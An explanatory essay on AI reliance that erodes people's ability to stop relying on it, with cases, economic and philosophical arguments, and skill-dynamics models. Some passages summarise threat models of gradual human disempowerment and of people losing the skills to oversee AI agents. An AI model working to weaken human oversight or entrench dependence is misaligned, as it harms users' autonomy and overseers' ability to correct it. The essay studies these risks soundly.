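# Reliance on AI that erodes the ability to stop relying on it

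## What this kind of reliance is and how to recognise it

Self-entrenching reliance on AI is reliance that weakens the abilities a person would need to stop, which makes further use more likely or stopping harder. Relying on AI means regularly letting it do something one would otherwise do oneself or get from other people, and much of this is harmless or useful. Writers have described the self-entrenching kind in students who have a chatbot do their exercises, programmers who have AI write their code, people who talk to a chatbot instead of a friend about their troubles, and staff who check AI output for their job. Discussions of it tend to combine three claims that each need their own evidence: that people perform worse without the AI after using it for a while, that they then rely on it more, and that the loss is hard to undo.

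*Stack Underflow*, published in The New Atlantis in summer 2026, is an account of this pattern by a software engineer at a large technology company. The engineer had been coding for over a decade, and had learned when people still typed programs line by line and spent hours or days finding the faults. By the time of the essay, much of the engineer's work was copying and pasting to and from an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision. When a colleague sent a technical question, the engineer pasted it into the agent and sent back the answer, reworded to sound human. In meetings, the engineer typed questions to the agent as people asked them. One week, half for fun, the engineer took a coding test alone. The problem was simple, and the engineer could have taught someone else the solution, but gave up because writing it "felt like coding on a typewriter".

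The engineer vividly describes losing a skill, but it is less clear that the loss led to anything. The engineer does not report using the agent more after the failed test, and big technology companies were telling their engineers to use AI anyway.

### Three conditions

Reliance is self-entrenching when all of the following hold:

1. Erosion: use leaves some capacity lower than it would otherwise have been.
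2. Need: the person needs that capacity in order to stop.
3. Feedback: the loss raises further use or the cost of stopping.

"Capacity" is meant broadly here. It includes the skill to do the task, friendships that could replace a chatbot, and the judgement to notice when the AI is doing badly and it is time to stop relying on it.

Reliance on AI can reinforce itself in several ways. Most simply, as a person's own work gets slower or worse, the advantage of using the AI grows, even if the AI has not improved. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) includes a mathematical model of this, in which people delegate more as the gap between the AI's capability and their own widens. Reliance can also grow through a loss of confidence. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026) describes a cycle in education in which students who offload their reasoning make less effort, trust the system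 too much, lose confidence in their own abilities and become more dependent. This could happen to a student who keeps most of their skill, because their beliefs about themselves drive the cycle. Finally, a person who has lost the knowledge needed to tell a good answer from a bad one has fewer chances to learn that they should not have given the AI the task.

When people lose some of a capacity they need in order to stop relying on AI, stopping becomes at least slightly harder. The feedback condition further requires that the difference be large enough to change what people do or what stopping would require of them. This has to be checked case by case, because the difference may be trivial, or something else may fill the gap, such as a colleague, a manual or an afternoon of practice.

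### What it is not

The most closely related concept is overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as accepting a system's output when the output is wrong, or delegating to the system when one should not. The paper's example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code that contains security holes. It distinguishes this failure of judgement in a particular instance from "overdependence", a lasting habit of substituting the system for one's own judgement and learning. Self-entrenching reliance is closer to overdependence, and it does not require the AI to make mistakes. An assistant that was always right could still leave its user unable to work without it, since the user would have less reason to stay in practice.

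Addiction is also different, because it involves craving. Allache, Auriacombe and colleagues (2026), in *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?*, describe craving as an intense, persistent and involuntary desire, and place loss of control at the core of addiction. They also cite other researchers' warning that the amount of use alone does not make an addiction. The engineer's story doesn't suggest craving; the engineer might gladly never open the agent again if the job allowed it. Conversely, someone could long for a nightly conversation with a chatbot while their friendships and ability to cope stay sound. Their desire would make it hard to stop, even though they had lost no ability. Researchers disagree about whether the word "addiction" fits chatbots at all. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, argue that it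 does, pointing to users who report familiar symptoms such as relapse, while Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question the concept.

The research literature does not distinguish between these ideas. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies of problematic AI use, found researchers using "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably. One questionnaire in the review put "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" in the same scale as "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend". A high score could mean compulsion, affection or both, and would not show whether the person had lost a skill.

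Ordinary deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse, meets the erosion condition but may not meet any others. In The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026), a former junior doctor recalls performing a lumbar puncture every couple of days for much of a six-month hospital job. The doctor has not done one in the 45 years since, and some of the skills from that job faded within months. This did not lead the doctor to rely on anything, because no device had taken over the lumbar punctures and the doctor no longer needed the skill. Most of what people forget over a lifetime likewise creates no reliance.

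Commercial lock-in raises the cost of leaving from outside the person, through contracts, stored data or workflows built around one product, and through plain habit. Shen and colleagues quote the message that the companion app Character.AI showed to users who were about to delete their accounts. It warned them that they would lose their chats, their characters and "the love that we shared". A useful way to tell the two apart is to imagine the customer moving to a rival service with all their data. Lock-in to the first company ends there. An engineer who can no longer write code takes that problem along to every vendor. (The Character.AI message plays on attachment as well as on data, so a real case can easily involve both.)

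### Losing a skill, and never getting it

This kind of reliance begins with cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to an outside aid. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, give calculators, satellite navigation and the internet as familiar examples. Whether offloading erodes an ability depends on how much of the work is handed over. In their example, a student with a maths problem might have the AI submit the answer, read through its solution, ask for an explanation, or ask only for a hint about where to begin. These options leave the student with very different amounts of practice.

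When offloading does take the practice away, an experienced professional may lose a skill, which is called deskilling, while a beginner may never acquire it, which some medical educators now call never-skilling. Developments Today's *Why the warning is gaining urgency* reports on a *Nature Medicine* article that uses the second term for trainees whose heavy early dependence on AI blocks the growth of clinical reasoning. The erosion condition is worded as a capacity "lower than it would otherwise have been" because a trainee's ability may never fall, and may even rise a little each year, yet end far below where ordinary training would have taken it. A deskilled professional who stops relying on AI has a former level to return to and some memory of working at it, whereas the trainee would have to learn the skill for the first time, perhaps while holding a job that assumes they already have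 it.

### Unable, put off by the cost, or unwilling

"I can't stop using it" can mean at least three things. The person may be unable to get an acceptable result without the AI in the time they have. They may be able to stop, but only by putting in much more effort or time, or by accepting much worse work. Or they may be able to stop quite easily and simply prefer not to.

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked young American chatbot users to describe dependence in their own words. The answers show how hard it is for users to tell whether they are unable to stop or unwilling to. One participant wrote, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot", but added that they knew, logically, that they could learn new things without one. By that account, the person is able to stop, but new problems now feel much more intimidating. Another,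 a programmer who had noticed their coding skills starting to atrophy, said that spending hours unaided on a problem "has a low return on investment". That is closer to unwillingness, and it may be a sensible judgement. These are the participants' impressions, and nobody tested what either of them could do without a chatbot.

By contrast, in Atomic Object's *Go on an AI Detox*, a developer describes switching off the AI features in their code editor after using them for several months. Their productivity dropped for the first few days, and they kept looking for suggestions that no longer appeared. They had only partly stopped, since they still pasted code into ChatGPT when they needed help, but the difficulties were modest.

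Unwillingness to stop using AI is not in itself a sign of harm, since people are entitled to prefer the easier way. But unwillingness can turn into inability over time. Each month without practice may make it harder to go back to doing without AI, which makes it a little more reasonable to carry on. Someone could lose the ability through a series of choices that each made sense, and not find out until they had to stop.

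### The conditions applied

| Case | Capacity at stake | Does use lower it? | Does stopping require it? | Does the loss feed back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacles | Eyesight | No | Yes | There is no loss to feed back |
| Calculator | Mental arithmetic | Yes, at least its speed | Yes | Barely |
| Satellite navigation | Finding and remembering routes | Plausibly | Yes, though maps and road signs help | In doubt |
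| Chatbot confidant | Friendships; handling one's own feelings | Only if the chatbot displaces people or practice | Yes | Plausible but in doubt |
| Coding assistant | Writing and debugging code | Some users say so | Yes | In doubt |
| Reviewer of AI output | Spotting errors; doing the work by hand | Plausibly | Yes | Plausible but in doubt |

A person can depend completely on a tool without the tool having eroded their ability to do without it. A very short-sighted person cannot drive without spectacles, but the cause is their eyesight, and when they take the spectacles off they see about as well as if they had never worn them.

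The calculator is a harder case because it does meet the erosion and need conditions. It falls outside the category because the loss matters so little. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that losing some speed at mental arithmetic is less worrying because the tool is highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They contrast this with chatbots, which may wear down writing, judgement and critical reasoning together and are not reliable in any of these areas. Satellite navigation is somewhere between the two, since a driver who has never learned the streets has more reason to follow the screen but can also use a map.

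Whether confiding in a chatbot erodes the ability to stop relying on it depends largely on what the conversations replace. One of Milton and colleagues' participants turned to AI for support when no humans were available, and it is hard to see what that would erode. Another chose the chatbot over people they knew in real life, which could weaken those relationships. Friendships differ from skills because they depend partly on other people. A lapsed programmer can practise alone, but a friend who has heard nothing for two years may no longer want to resume the friendship.

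Rising use of coding assistants does not by itself show this kind of reliance, even though they look like the clearest case of it. Developers may rely on them more because their own skills have faded, because the assistants keep improving, or because their bosses insist. Only fading skills would make the reliance self-entrenching, and all three causes look the same from outside.

When reliance on AI erodes a reviewer's skills, it erodes the ones they need to notice the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that continued use of AI agents can wear away the skills people need to oversee them, and that people need solid knowledge of the work to take over when automation fails. If that is right, a reviewer who is losing these skills will find fewer errors, and may take this as a sign that the AI can be trusted with more. The reviewer would then be unable to do the work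 by hand or to tell that someone should.

### Taking the AI away

A withdrawal test measures how well people perform after losing access to AI, compared with people who never had it or with their own earlier results. The engineer's coding test was a rough one, with a single subject and only memory for comparison.

Results gathered while a person is using AI cannot show whether the person's own ability has eroded, because they measure the person and the tool together. Suppose an analyst scores 70 out of 100 alone and 90 with an AI, and a year later scores 50 alone and still 90 with the AI. An employer who sees only the assisted work sees no change. If the employer compared the assisted and unassisted scores, the AI's contribution would seem to have doubled, from 20 points to 40, even though the only change was that the analyst had got worse.

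Comparing people with their own earlier results can reveal deskilling, but it is little use for detecting never-skilling, because a beginner has no earlier skill to measure. Detecting never-skilling requires a comparison with similar people who learned without the AI. The timing of the test also affects the result. The Atomic Object developer would have looked worse on the second day than a few weeks later, and part of any early drop may come from unfamiliarity with the old tools. Distress should be assessed separately, because a person who is sad to lose a chatbot is attached to it but may still cope well without it.

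A single withdrawal test, even a careful one, can only show whether the erosion condition is met. To learn whether reliance then increases, researchers have to offer the AI again and measure how much people use it. They can learn how hard the loss is to undo only by withholding the AI, letting people practise and testing them again.

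## Arguments for and against counting it as a separate harm

Deskilling, overreliance, addiction and lock-in already cover parts of this pattern, so a new category needs justification. The three main arguments for one are that losing the ability to stop is a harm in itself, that it undermines the person's consent, and that it makes other harms harder to fix.

### Option value

The argument about cost comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices such as whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows what the land will turn out to be worth. An owner who leaves the land alone this year can still build on it next year. An owner who builds this year cannot get the wilderness back, whatever anyone learns about it later. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

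1. People will know more later than they do now about how good an AI system is, what it costs and what it does to them.
2. That knowledge is worth more to someone who can still act on it by stopping.
3. Self-entrenching reliance makes stopping harder.
4. Therefore, starting to rely on the system has a cost that a forecast of average results leaves out.

Suppose a translator is deciding how much work to hand to an AI system over the next two years. In the first year, handing over everything would earn £60,000, while doing enough by hand to stay in practice would earn £50,000. There is an even chance that by the second year the system will be excellent and handing over everything will earn £80,000. Otherwise its quality will fall or its price will jump, and relying on it will earn only £10,000. A translator who has stayed in practice can choose to earn £50,000 by hand in the second year instead,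 but one who has let the system do everything can't go back to working by hand and must rely on the system.

| First-year choice | Year one | Year two, if the system is excellent | Year two, if it gets worse | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over everything | 60 | 80 | 10 | 105 |
| Stay in practice | 50 | 80 | 50 | 115 |

A translator who stays in practice earns 50 in the first year and can see how the system has turned out before choosing a method for the second. They then earn either 80 or 50, an average of 65, for a total of 115. Handing everything over from the start earns less, 60 + 45 = 105. A quick calculation that uses averages throughout would wrongly favor handing everything over, because it fixes the second year's method in advance. Relying on the system in the second year earns 45 on average, less than the 50 from working by hand, so staying in practice would appear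 to earn only 50 + 50 = 100. The option value is the difference between 115 and 100, or 15.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the general formula. In the translator example, the option value is E[max(A, H)] − max(E[A], E[H]), or 65 − 50, where A is second-year earnings with the system, H is second-year earnings by hand, and E is the average over what might happen. The option value can never be negative, because someone who waits can always do what they would have done anyway. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the translator cares only about average earnings.

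Small changes to the numbers reverse the conclusion. If the chance of an excellent system were above 75%, the translator should hand everything over despite being unable to go back. They should also do so if they could relearn the trade in the second year at a cost of less than 20. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher never thought irreversibility alone ruled out an action.

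Waiting is also useful only if people can get the information without taking the irreversible step. If the translator could find out how good the system was only by handing all their work over to it, they would learn nothing by staying in practice and would be back to comparing 105 with 100. Fisher and Hanemann think this situation is fairly rare in environmental decisions, because scientists can usually study a forest without cutting it down. The situation with AI is probably mixed, since a translator can learn a lot about a system's quality from light use and from colleagues but may learn how fast their own skill fades only by letting it fade.

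The effects of doing without AI can also be hard to reverse. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes this point about climate policy: a government cannot recover the money it spends by acting early or undo the warming that results from delay. A translator who works more slowly without AI for a year may likewise lose clients permanently. The chapter also describes a study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, in which option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. The same could easily be true of AI, and how much the system helps may matter far more than the lost chance to quit.

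The bigger objection to a separate category is that it would count one loss twice. Fisher and Hanemann describe option value as a correction to an analysis that ignored future learning, and an analysis that allowed for learning from the start would not need it. In the translator's case, the harm of being unable to stop is the poor second year that follows, so the lost option should not be added to it. The option value argument does show that people who ignore how hard it will be to stop will underestimate the harm of starting.

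### Consent

Most people start using a chatbot freely. The consent argument concerns what that first choice can justify later:

1. A person's agreement to use a system justifies later use only while they could realistically refuse.
2. Self-entrenching reliance makes refusing harder the longer it goes on.
3. Therefore, the original agreement does not settle whether later use is acceptable, and the fact that the person carries on is weak evidence that they still agree.

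*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes a similar "autonomy trap", in which people freely agree to something that later reduces their freedom in ways they could not have fully understood when they agreed.

The first premise is too strong. People take out mortgages, move abroad and have children, and few people think their consent lapses once backing out becomes difficult. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill set the limit at a much more extreme case. He denied that people could sell themselves into slavery, because that one choice gives up all later ones. Someone who gets worse at translation can still make other choices.

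A weaker and more plausible premise is that consent to something hard to reverse covers the later stages if the person understood roughly how hard it would be to leave. A mortgage contract states how long it runs and what early repayment costs. No chatbot comes with an estimate of how much slower its user will be without it after two years, and at present nobody could write one. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, argue that people notice the convenience and the result each time they use AI but are unaware of the loss building up. The initial choice to use AI may also be less free than it seems. One student in *From Substitution to Scaffolding* observed that people who are under stress and believe they have no other option easily slip into using AI casually.

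Margondai and colleagues call the end of this process "preference inversion". A person in this state prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task to the required standard alone, and denies or plays down the loss. All three conditions must hold, so someone who likes the AI because it is quicker, and who either could still do the work or knows what they have given up, is delegating sensibly. The idea is theoretical, and the paper has no data on how many people reach this state.

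There is a good case that people can rely on AI and keep their autonomy. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), which is about emotional support from AI, suggests that users remain autonomous when they choose the guidance voluntarily, direct it towards their own goals and evaluate it before acting on it. The standard is sensible, and many users presumably meet it. But evaluating advice takes some of the same ability that reliance may erode, so a user could meet the standard in the first year and fail it in the third without ever deciding to hand over more control.

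### Error correction

The last argument is about what the loss does to other problems:

1. People limit most harms from AI by noticing them and then changing what they do.
2. Noticing takes some knowledge of the work, and changing course takes a workable alternative.
3. Self-entrenching reliance can wear away both.
4. Therefore, it makes other harms last longer and do more damage.

Suppose a hospital's AI system keeps making a particular dosing mistake, and the staff have a 50% chance of spotting it each month. On average, the mistake will last two months. If the staff get out of practice and their chance falls to 10%, the mistake will last ten months and do five times as much damage, even though the system is no worse than before.

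Noticing a mistake is also not enough to stop relying on AI. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) quotes a physicist working alongside cancer doctors: "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." The physicist can still see a possible error but is less willing to act on it. Others in the study resisted the decline by finding ways to keep in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for an organisation, which may have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off but nothing to replace it with. Delay can make stopping harder. In Park and colleagues' model, skill grows back in proportion to how much is left, so a group that has lost nearly all of it barely recovers.

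Someone other than the person relying on the AI may catch its mistakes, though, such as a pharmacist who notices a wrong dose, an auditor, or a different AI system. Some errors also become obvious from their results, even to people who could not do the work themselves. The argument is therefore strongest when everyone who might catch a mistake relies on the same system and bad work looks much like good work. An organisation is at much less risk from any one worker's fading skill if it has an independent fallback, some people who still know the job, and a rehearsed way of switching over.

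Still, of the three arguments, this one gives the best reason to treat the loss differently from ordinary deskilling. A doctor who can no longer tell when the AI is wrong is exposed to every mistake it makes, which is a broader loss than forgetting how to do a single procedure such as a lumbar puncture.

### Radical monopoly

The social critic Ivan Illich described something similar in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). He used the term "radical monopoly" for the dominance of a type of product rather than a brand. If Coca-Cola is the only soft drink on sale, a thirsty person can still drink water. Illich thought cars in Los Angeles were different because they had shaped the city so thoroughly that people could hardly get around it on foot. A driver could swap a Chevrolet for a Ford but could not easily stop driving. He thought radical monopolies arose when people gave up things they could do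 for themselves and each other in exchange for something "better" that only a major tool could provide.

One of Illich's examples is burial in Mexico. A generation earlier, families had handled almost everything after a death except digging the grave and blessing the body. When funeral homes opened in the big cities, they struggled to find clients because people still knew how to bury their dead. During the 1960s the funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and began to sell packages, and legislators then moved to make undertakers compulsory. Knowing how to manage a burial protected families from dependence for a while. In Illich's account, they lost that protection mainly because of who controlled the cemeteries and the law, rather than because they forgot what to do.

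Illich's idea differs from self-entrenching reliance mainly in that people's surroundings change, rather than their abilities. Someone in Los Angeles may be perfectly able to walk, but the city has changed in ways that make walking impractical. Similarly, if enough people confide in chatbots, a local support group could close, even for those who have never used one. Illich also applied his idea to schools and modern medicine, which shows how broad such a category can become, since most people are quite happy to depend on a hospital. Evidence that people can no longer manage without something is therefore not enough to show that they would be better off without it.

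### From one person to a whole society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument about society as a whole. It claims that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Firms need workers, whose wages also make them customers worth serving. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI takes over this work, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less power to make them. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

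The obvious remedies can deepen the dependence. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money but depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that problems in the economy, politics and culture would reinforce each other in this way until the loss of human influence was effectively permanent, and that this could plausibly end in human extinction.

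Most of this is not self-entrenching reliance in the sense used here. People could keep all their skills and still lose their bargaining power because machines did the same work more cheaply. The two ideas overlap in what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the human skills for it, which makes the AI more necessary when it arrives. For example, a student who stops learning Japanese because translation will soon be free loses a fallback before starting to rely on AI.

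*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption has held up well so far. The scenarios also assume that people will watch their influence shrink for years and fail to reverse course, which is more doubtful. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies gaining from the change would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. This is the error-correction argument applied to a whole society that loses the means to correct itself.

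### The argument from neglect

A more practical reason for a separate category is that AI safety researchers have hardly looked at the problem. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for relevant keywords. Of roughly 18,000 papers from 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only 10 dealt with threats to thinking and mental health. The search found no papers on deskilling and only two on addiction. Technical documents from seven major families of AI models, published between 2022 and 2025, also gave these topics little attention.

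Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons. Companies focus on what the law requires and what makes customers trust the product, and academic researchers tend to follow them. Some harms are also much easier to test for than others. A tester can find a violent or abusive passage in a single reply, but a fading skill shows up only over many conversations.

A keyword search can miss papers that use different words, and Chalkidis and Søgaard present their results as a baseline rather than a full count. But the search would have to have missed many papers to change the overall result. *Brainrot* treats deskilling and addiction as two overlooked risks. That neglect is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't by itself justify a further category that combines them. A company could start testing for both without ever asking whether users who had lost a skill could get it back.

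### Plato's complaint about writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on written marks instead of their own memories. People have since had similar worries about the printing press, the calculator and the search engine. Margondai and colleagues accept that these inventions shifted mental work without causing the collapse that critics feared. Anyone who counts reliance on AI as a separate harm therefore needs to explain why AI would be different.

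Writing was probably self-entrenching too. Few people today could recite a long epic from memory, but a society that gave up writing would need many who could. The less people can remember, the more they have to write down. Writing plausibly meets all three conditions from the definition, yet it is one of the best inventions in history, so meeting them cannot be enough to make something harmful.

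Margondai and colleagues offer three reasons to worry more about AI than about earlier tools. AI can take over judgement, whereas writing took over memory and calculators took over arithmetic. Many AI products, unlike calculators, are also designed to keep people using them. And a personalised system learns more about its user while the user practises less, although this does not apply to systems that retain nothing. The point about judgement is the most important, since people need judgement to decide whether they are relying on AI too much. The point about incentives applies more to companion apps than to coding tools, whose buyers mostly want the job finished.

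Illich admired the alphabet and the printing press because almost anyone could learn to use them, the materials were cheap, and outsiders could not easily control them. Even the Soviet government failed to stop people passing around forbidden typescripts. By contrast, the company behind an AI system can change it, raise its price or withdraw it. These differences make relying on AI riskier than relying on writing, but whether the reliance is bad still depends on the tool.

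### The extended mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a tool can be part of a person's mind. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps everything he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains.

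If "The Extended Mind" is right that a dependable tool can be part of a person's mind, a programmer with a dependable AI assistant may have lost nothing. The programmer's abilities would include the assistant, and testing them without it would be like taking away the notebook that Otto, the paper's example, uses as his memory. The test would measure how badly people cope with losing part of their minds, which is little reason to object to the assistant.

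The objection shows that a fall in unaided performance is not automatically a loss, but it doesn't make the dependence any safer. If an assistant is part of the programmer's mind, then a company can change that part overnight or start charging more for it. Otto owns his notebook, and its contents stay the same until he changes them. He also wrote the entries himself, having accepted them as true, whereas a chatbot keeps producing answers that its user has never considered. A small AI model that ran on the programmer's own computer and never changed would be more like the notebook, and there would be less reason to worry about relying on it.

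### The division of labour

Almost nobody in a rich country can grow their own food, make their own clothes and set their own broken bones. People gave up these skills because others could do the work better, and they are much richer for it. A person who lets AI write their code seems to be relying on it the way everyone relies on farmers and surgeons.

For one person with one skill, this objection is often right. If a shopkeeper forgets how to do the accounts because software does them, the shopkeeper can hire an accountant when the software fails, because accountants still exist. When people specialise, a skill moves from many people to a few, who practise it more and train successors. If AI takes over the specialists' work as well, there may eventually be nobody to hire. The whole group would then have lost the skill, and testing individual shopkeepers would not reveal that.

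Trade also leaves people dependent on each other. The farmer needs customers about as much as they need the farmer, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this mutual need gives ordinary people their influence. An AI system doesn't need its users in the same way, although the company that sells it does. Specialisation can also leave understanding intact. Illich noticed that people could fully understand what a goldsmith did without being able to do it. That kind of understanding helps a customer recognise bad work. Someone who has delegated a task so completely that they no longer understand it may be unable to judge the work as well as unable to do it.

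### Rational addiction

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that addiction can be a reasonable choice. In their model, a product is addictive if having consumed more of it in the past makes the next unit more worthwhile. The effect of past consumption fades over time unless the person keeps consuming. The person knows this from the start and chooses how much to consume each year to give themselves the best life overall. If they become dependent, they have already weighed the dependence against the benefits and decided that the benefits were greater.

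The model fits AI well if the stock is the amount of work a person has delegated in the past, since delegating becomes more attractive as their own skill fades. A 60-year-old accountant who plans to retire in three years might foresee this and still delegate everything. There seems to be nothing wrong with that choice, and it would be a mistake to call it a harm because the accountant can no longer do the work by hand.

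Few people are in the accountant's position. A 20-year-old can't know how fast a skill will fade, what AI will cost in 2040 or which skills they will want by then. Someone whose employer requires them to use AI isn't choosing in Becker and Murphy's sense. The model also leaves out effects on other people. A surgeon might reasonably accept becoming dependent on AI while the patients bear much of the risk, and the next section describes a model in which informed people adopt AI and still end up producing less in the long run. Whether anyone should interfere with people's choices is a separate question about particular products and laws. But these objections suggest that even Becker and Murphy's far-sighted consumer would want measurements of how hard it is to stop, since they couldn't make the calculation without them.

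### Specific skills and general ability

The objection with the most direct support from psychology comes from a review by Cash and colleagues, which distinguishes learned skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention. People acquire and keep skills through practice, so Cash and colleagues expect that handing a task entirely to AI will weaken the skill. Basic abilities seem much more stable. Years of research on brain training have found that people get better at the tasks they practise, with little sign of broader improvement, so perhaps losing practice does little to weaken basic abilities either.

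Someone whose basic abilities are intact can relearn a skill, and Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that relearning is faster than learning the first time. The loss may therefore be both narrow and fairly easy to repair, in which case self-entrenching reliance would look like ordinary rustiness.

The evidence on basic abilities is indirect, because failing to improve an ability through training does not prove that it cannot decline. Cash and colleagues note that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and they leave open whether handing tasks to AI for decades, or from early childhood, could also affect them. Even if they are right that basic abilities will be fine, people need particular skills to stop relying on AI. An engineer who has forgotten how to debug cannot fix a program right away, even with an excellent working memory. Margondai and colleagues make this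 point about pilots and doctors, who may have to take over in an emergency without time to practice first. Faster relearning does not help a trainee who never acquired the skill.

The review is good evidence against the fear that AI will make people generally stupid. It also makes permanent loss less likely for people who were skilled to begin with. The remaining question is whether people can recover their skills in the time they have.

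### When the category would be redundant

The category would be redundant if the feedback condition made no practical difference, for example if studies found that people who had lost skills to AI used it no more than before and recovered after a few weeks of practice. "Deskilling" would then describe everything that had happened to them, and existing research on addiction and lock-in could cover other cases. There are also rival labels. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* describes "chronic harms" that build up after a period without symptoms, while Margondai and colleagues propose a "surrender threshold", beyond which taking back control becomes much harder. If they are right, unaided performance will hold up for a while and then drop sharply. Self-entrenching reliance could also develop at a steady rate, so evidence against a sudden drop would not rule it out.

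If the feedback does matter, the category captures a difference between products that the others miss. Two writing assistants could each leave their users scoring 10 points lower without them after a year. Once the assistants are switched off, users of the first might recover within a month, while users of the second might still be 10 points down after six months and use it more than before when they get it back. A test of unaided writing on the first day without the assistants would show the same harm in both groups, and the later difference could arise even if nobody were addicted or locked in by a contract.

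Self-entrenchment is better understood as a property of some reliance than as a harm in itself, much as irreversibility is a property of some environmental damage. It can be harmless, as in the example of writing, or worth accepting, as for the retiring accountant. How much it matters depends on how likely the system is to fail its users, what they could fall back on, and who else would suffer. A school choosing between the two writing assistants would have good reason to prefer the first, even if the second produced slightly better essays.

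## Mathematical models of when people can and do return

Someone who has lost a skill through using AI might stay reliant on AI because the skill will not come back, or because it would come back but they never go without AI for long enough. The two cases look the same from outside, but they are easy to tell apart in a mathematical model, because one can remove the AI from the equations and see whether the skill recovers.

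Many of the models are about bistability, where two stable outcomes are possible under the same conditions and which one occurs depends on history. For example, two law firms might have the same AI system at the same price. In one, the lawyers draft their own contracts, are good at it and see little reason to hand the work over. In the other, they have left drafting to the AI for years, are now bad at it and see little reason to take it back. Neither firm is likely to change, and the difference between them comes from their histories, not from the AI.

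Bistability usually brings hysteresis, in which removing the cause of a change does not undo it. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example. It sets the value of a fully skilled person's work at 1 and slowly raises the benefit of using AI. Few people use AI until the benefit reaches about 0.925, when most of the population switches. If the benefit then falls, people keep using AI until it drops to about 0.325. At a benefit of 0.6, either almost everyone or almost no one might be using AI, depending on whether the benefit had earlier reached about 0.925.

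In the equations below, S is a person's skill without AI, u is the share of their work they give to AI, and dS/dt is the rate at which their skill changes.

### A loss that people can foresee

The simplest model has no bistability in its basic form, and people in it can always recover. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, assume that skill follows

dS/dt = κS̄(1 − u) − κS

where S̄ is the highest skill the person could reach and κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. Practice on the remaining share of work, 1 − u, pushes skill up, and forgetting pulls it down. Someone who always gives the AI the same share ends up with skill S̄(1 − u), so an analyst who hands over half the work eventually has half their potential skill.

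Output depends on skill and on the AI:

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

Here α is the part of the AI's contribution that is the same for every user, β measures how much the contribution depends on the user's skill, and γ reflects the smaller gain from each further task handed over, since people hand over the easiest tasks first. The person chooses u to maximize total output over time, discounted at a rate of δ a year.

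When β = 1 the AI helps skilled and unskilled people equally, and output simplifies to S + αu − γu². The best choice is then

u = [α − κS̄/(δ + κ)] / 2γ

The subtracted term accounts for the skill that will be lost later. With α = 1, γ = 1, κ = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and S̄ = 1, this term is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so u = 0.25/2 = 0.125, and the person gives the AI an eighth of the work.

| | Skill | Output |
|---|---|---|
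| Without AI | 1 | 1 |
| Just after adopting AI | 1 | 1.11 |
| About seven years later | 0.89 | 1 |
| In the long run | 0.875 | 0.98 |

The person knows all this in advance and still adopts the AI, because the seven good years come first and the small shortfall comes later, when it counts for less. Discounted output adds up to about 10.16 with AI and 10 without it.

If the AI disappears after many years, output drops at once from 0.98 to 0.875. Skill then recovers, closing half the remaining gap every 2.3 years. The person needs about seven years to produce as much alone as they did with the AI.

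In this example, the person loses skill, but their reliance is not self-entrenching. The AI adds the same amount to output however skilled the person is, so they keep giving it an eighth of the work as their skill falls.

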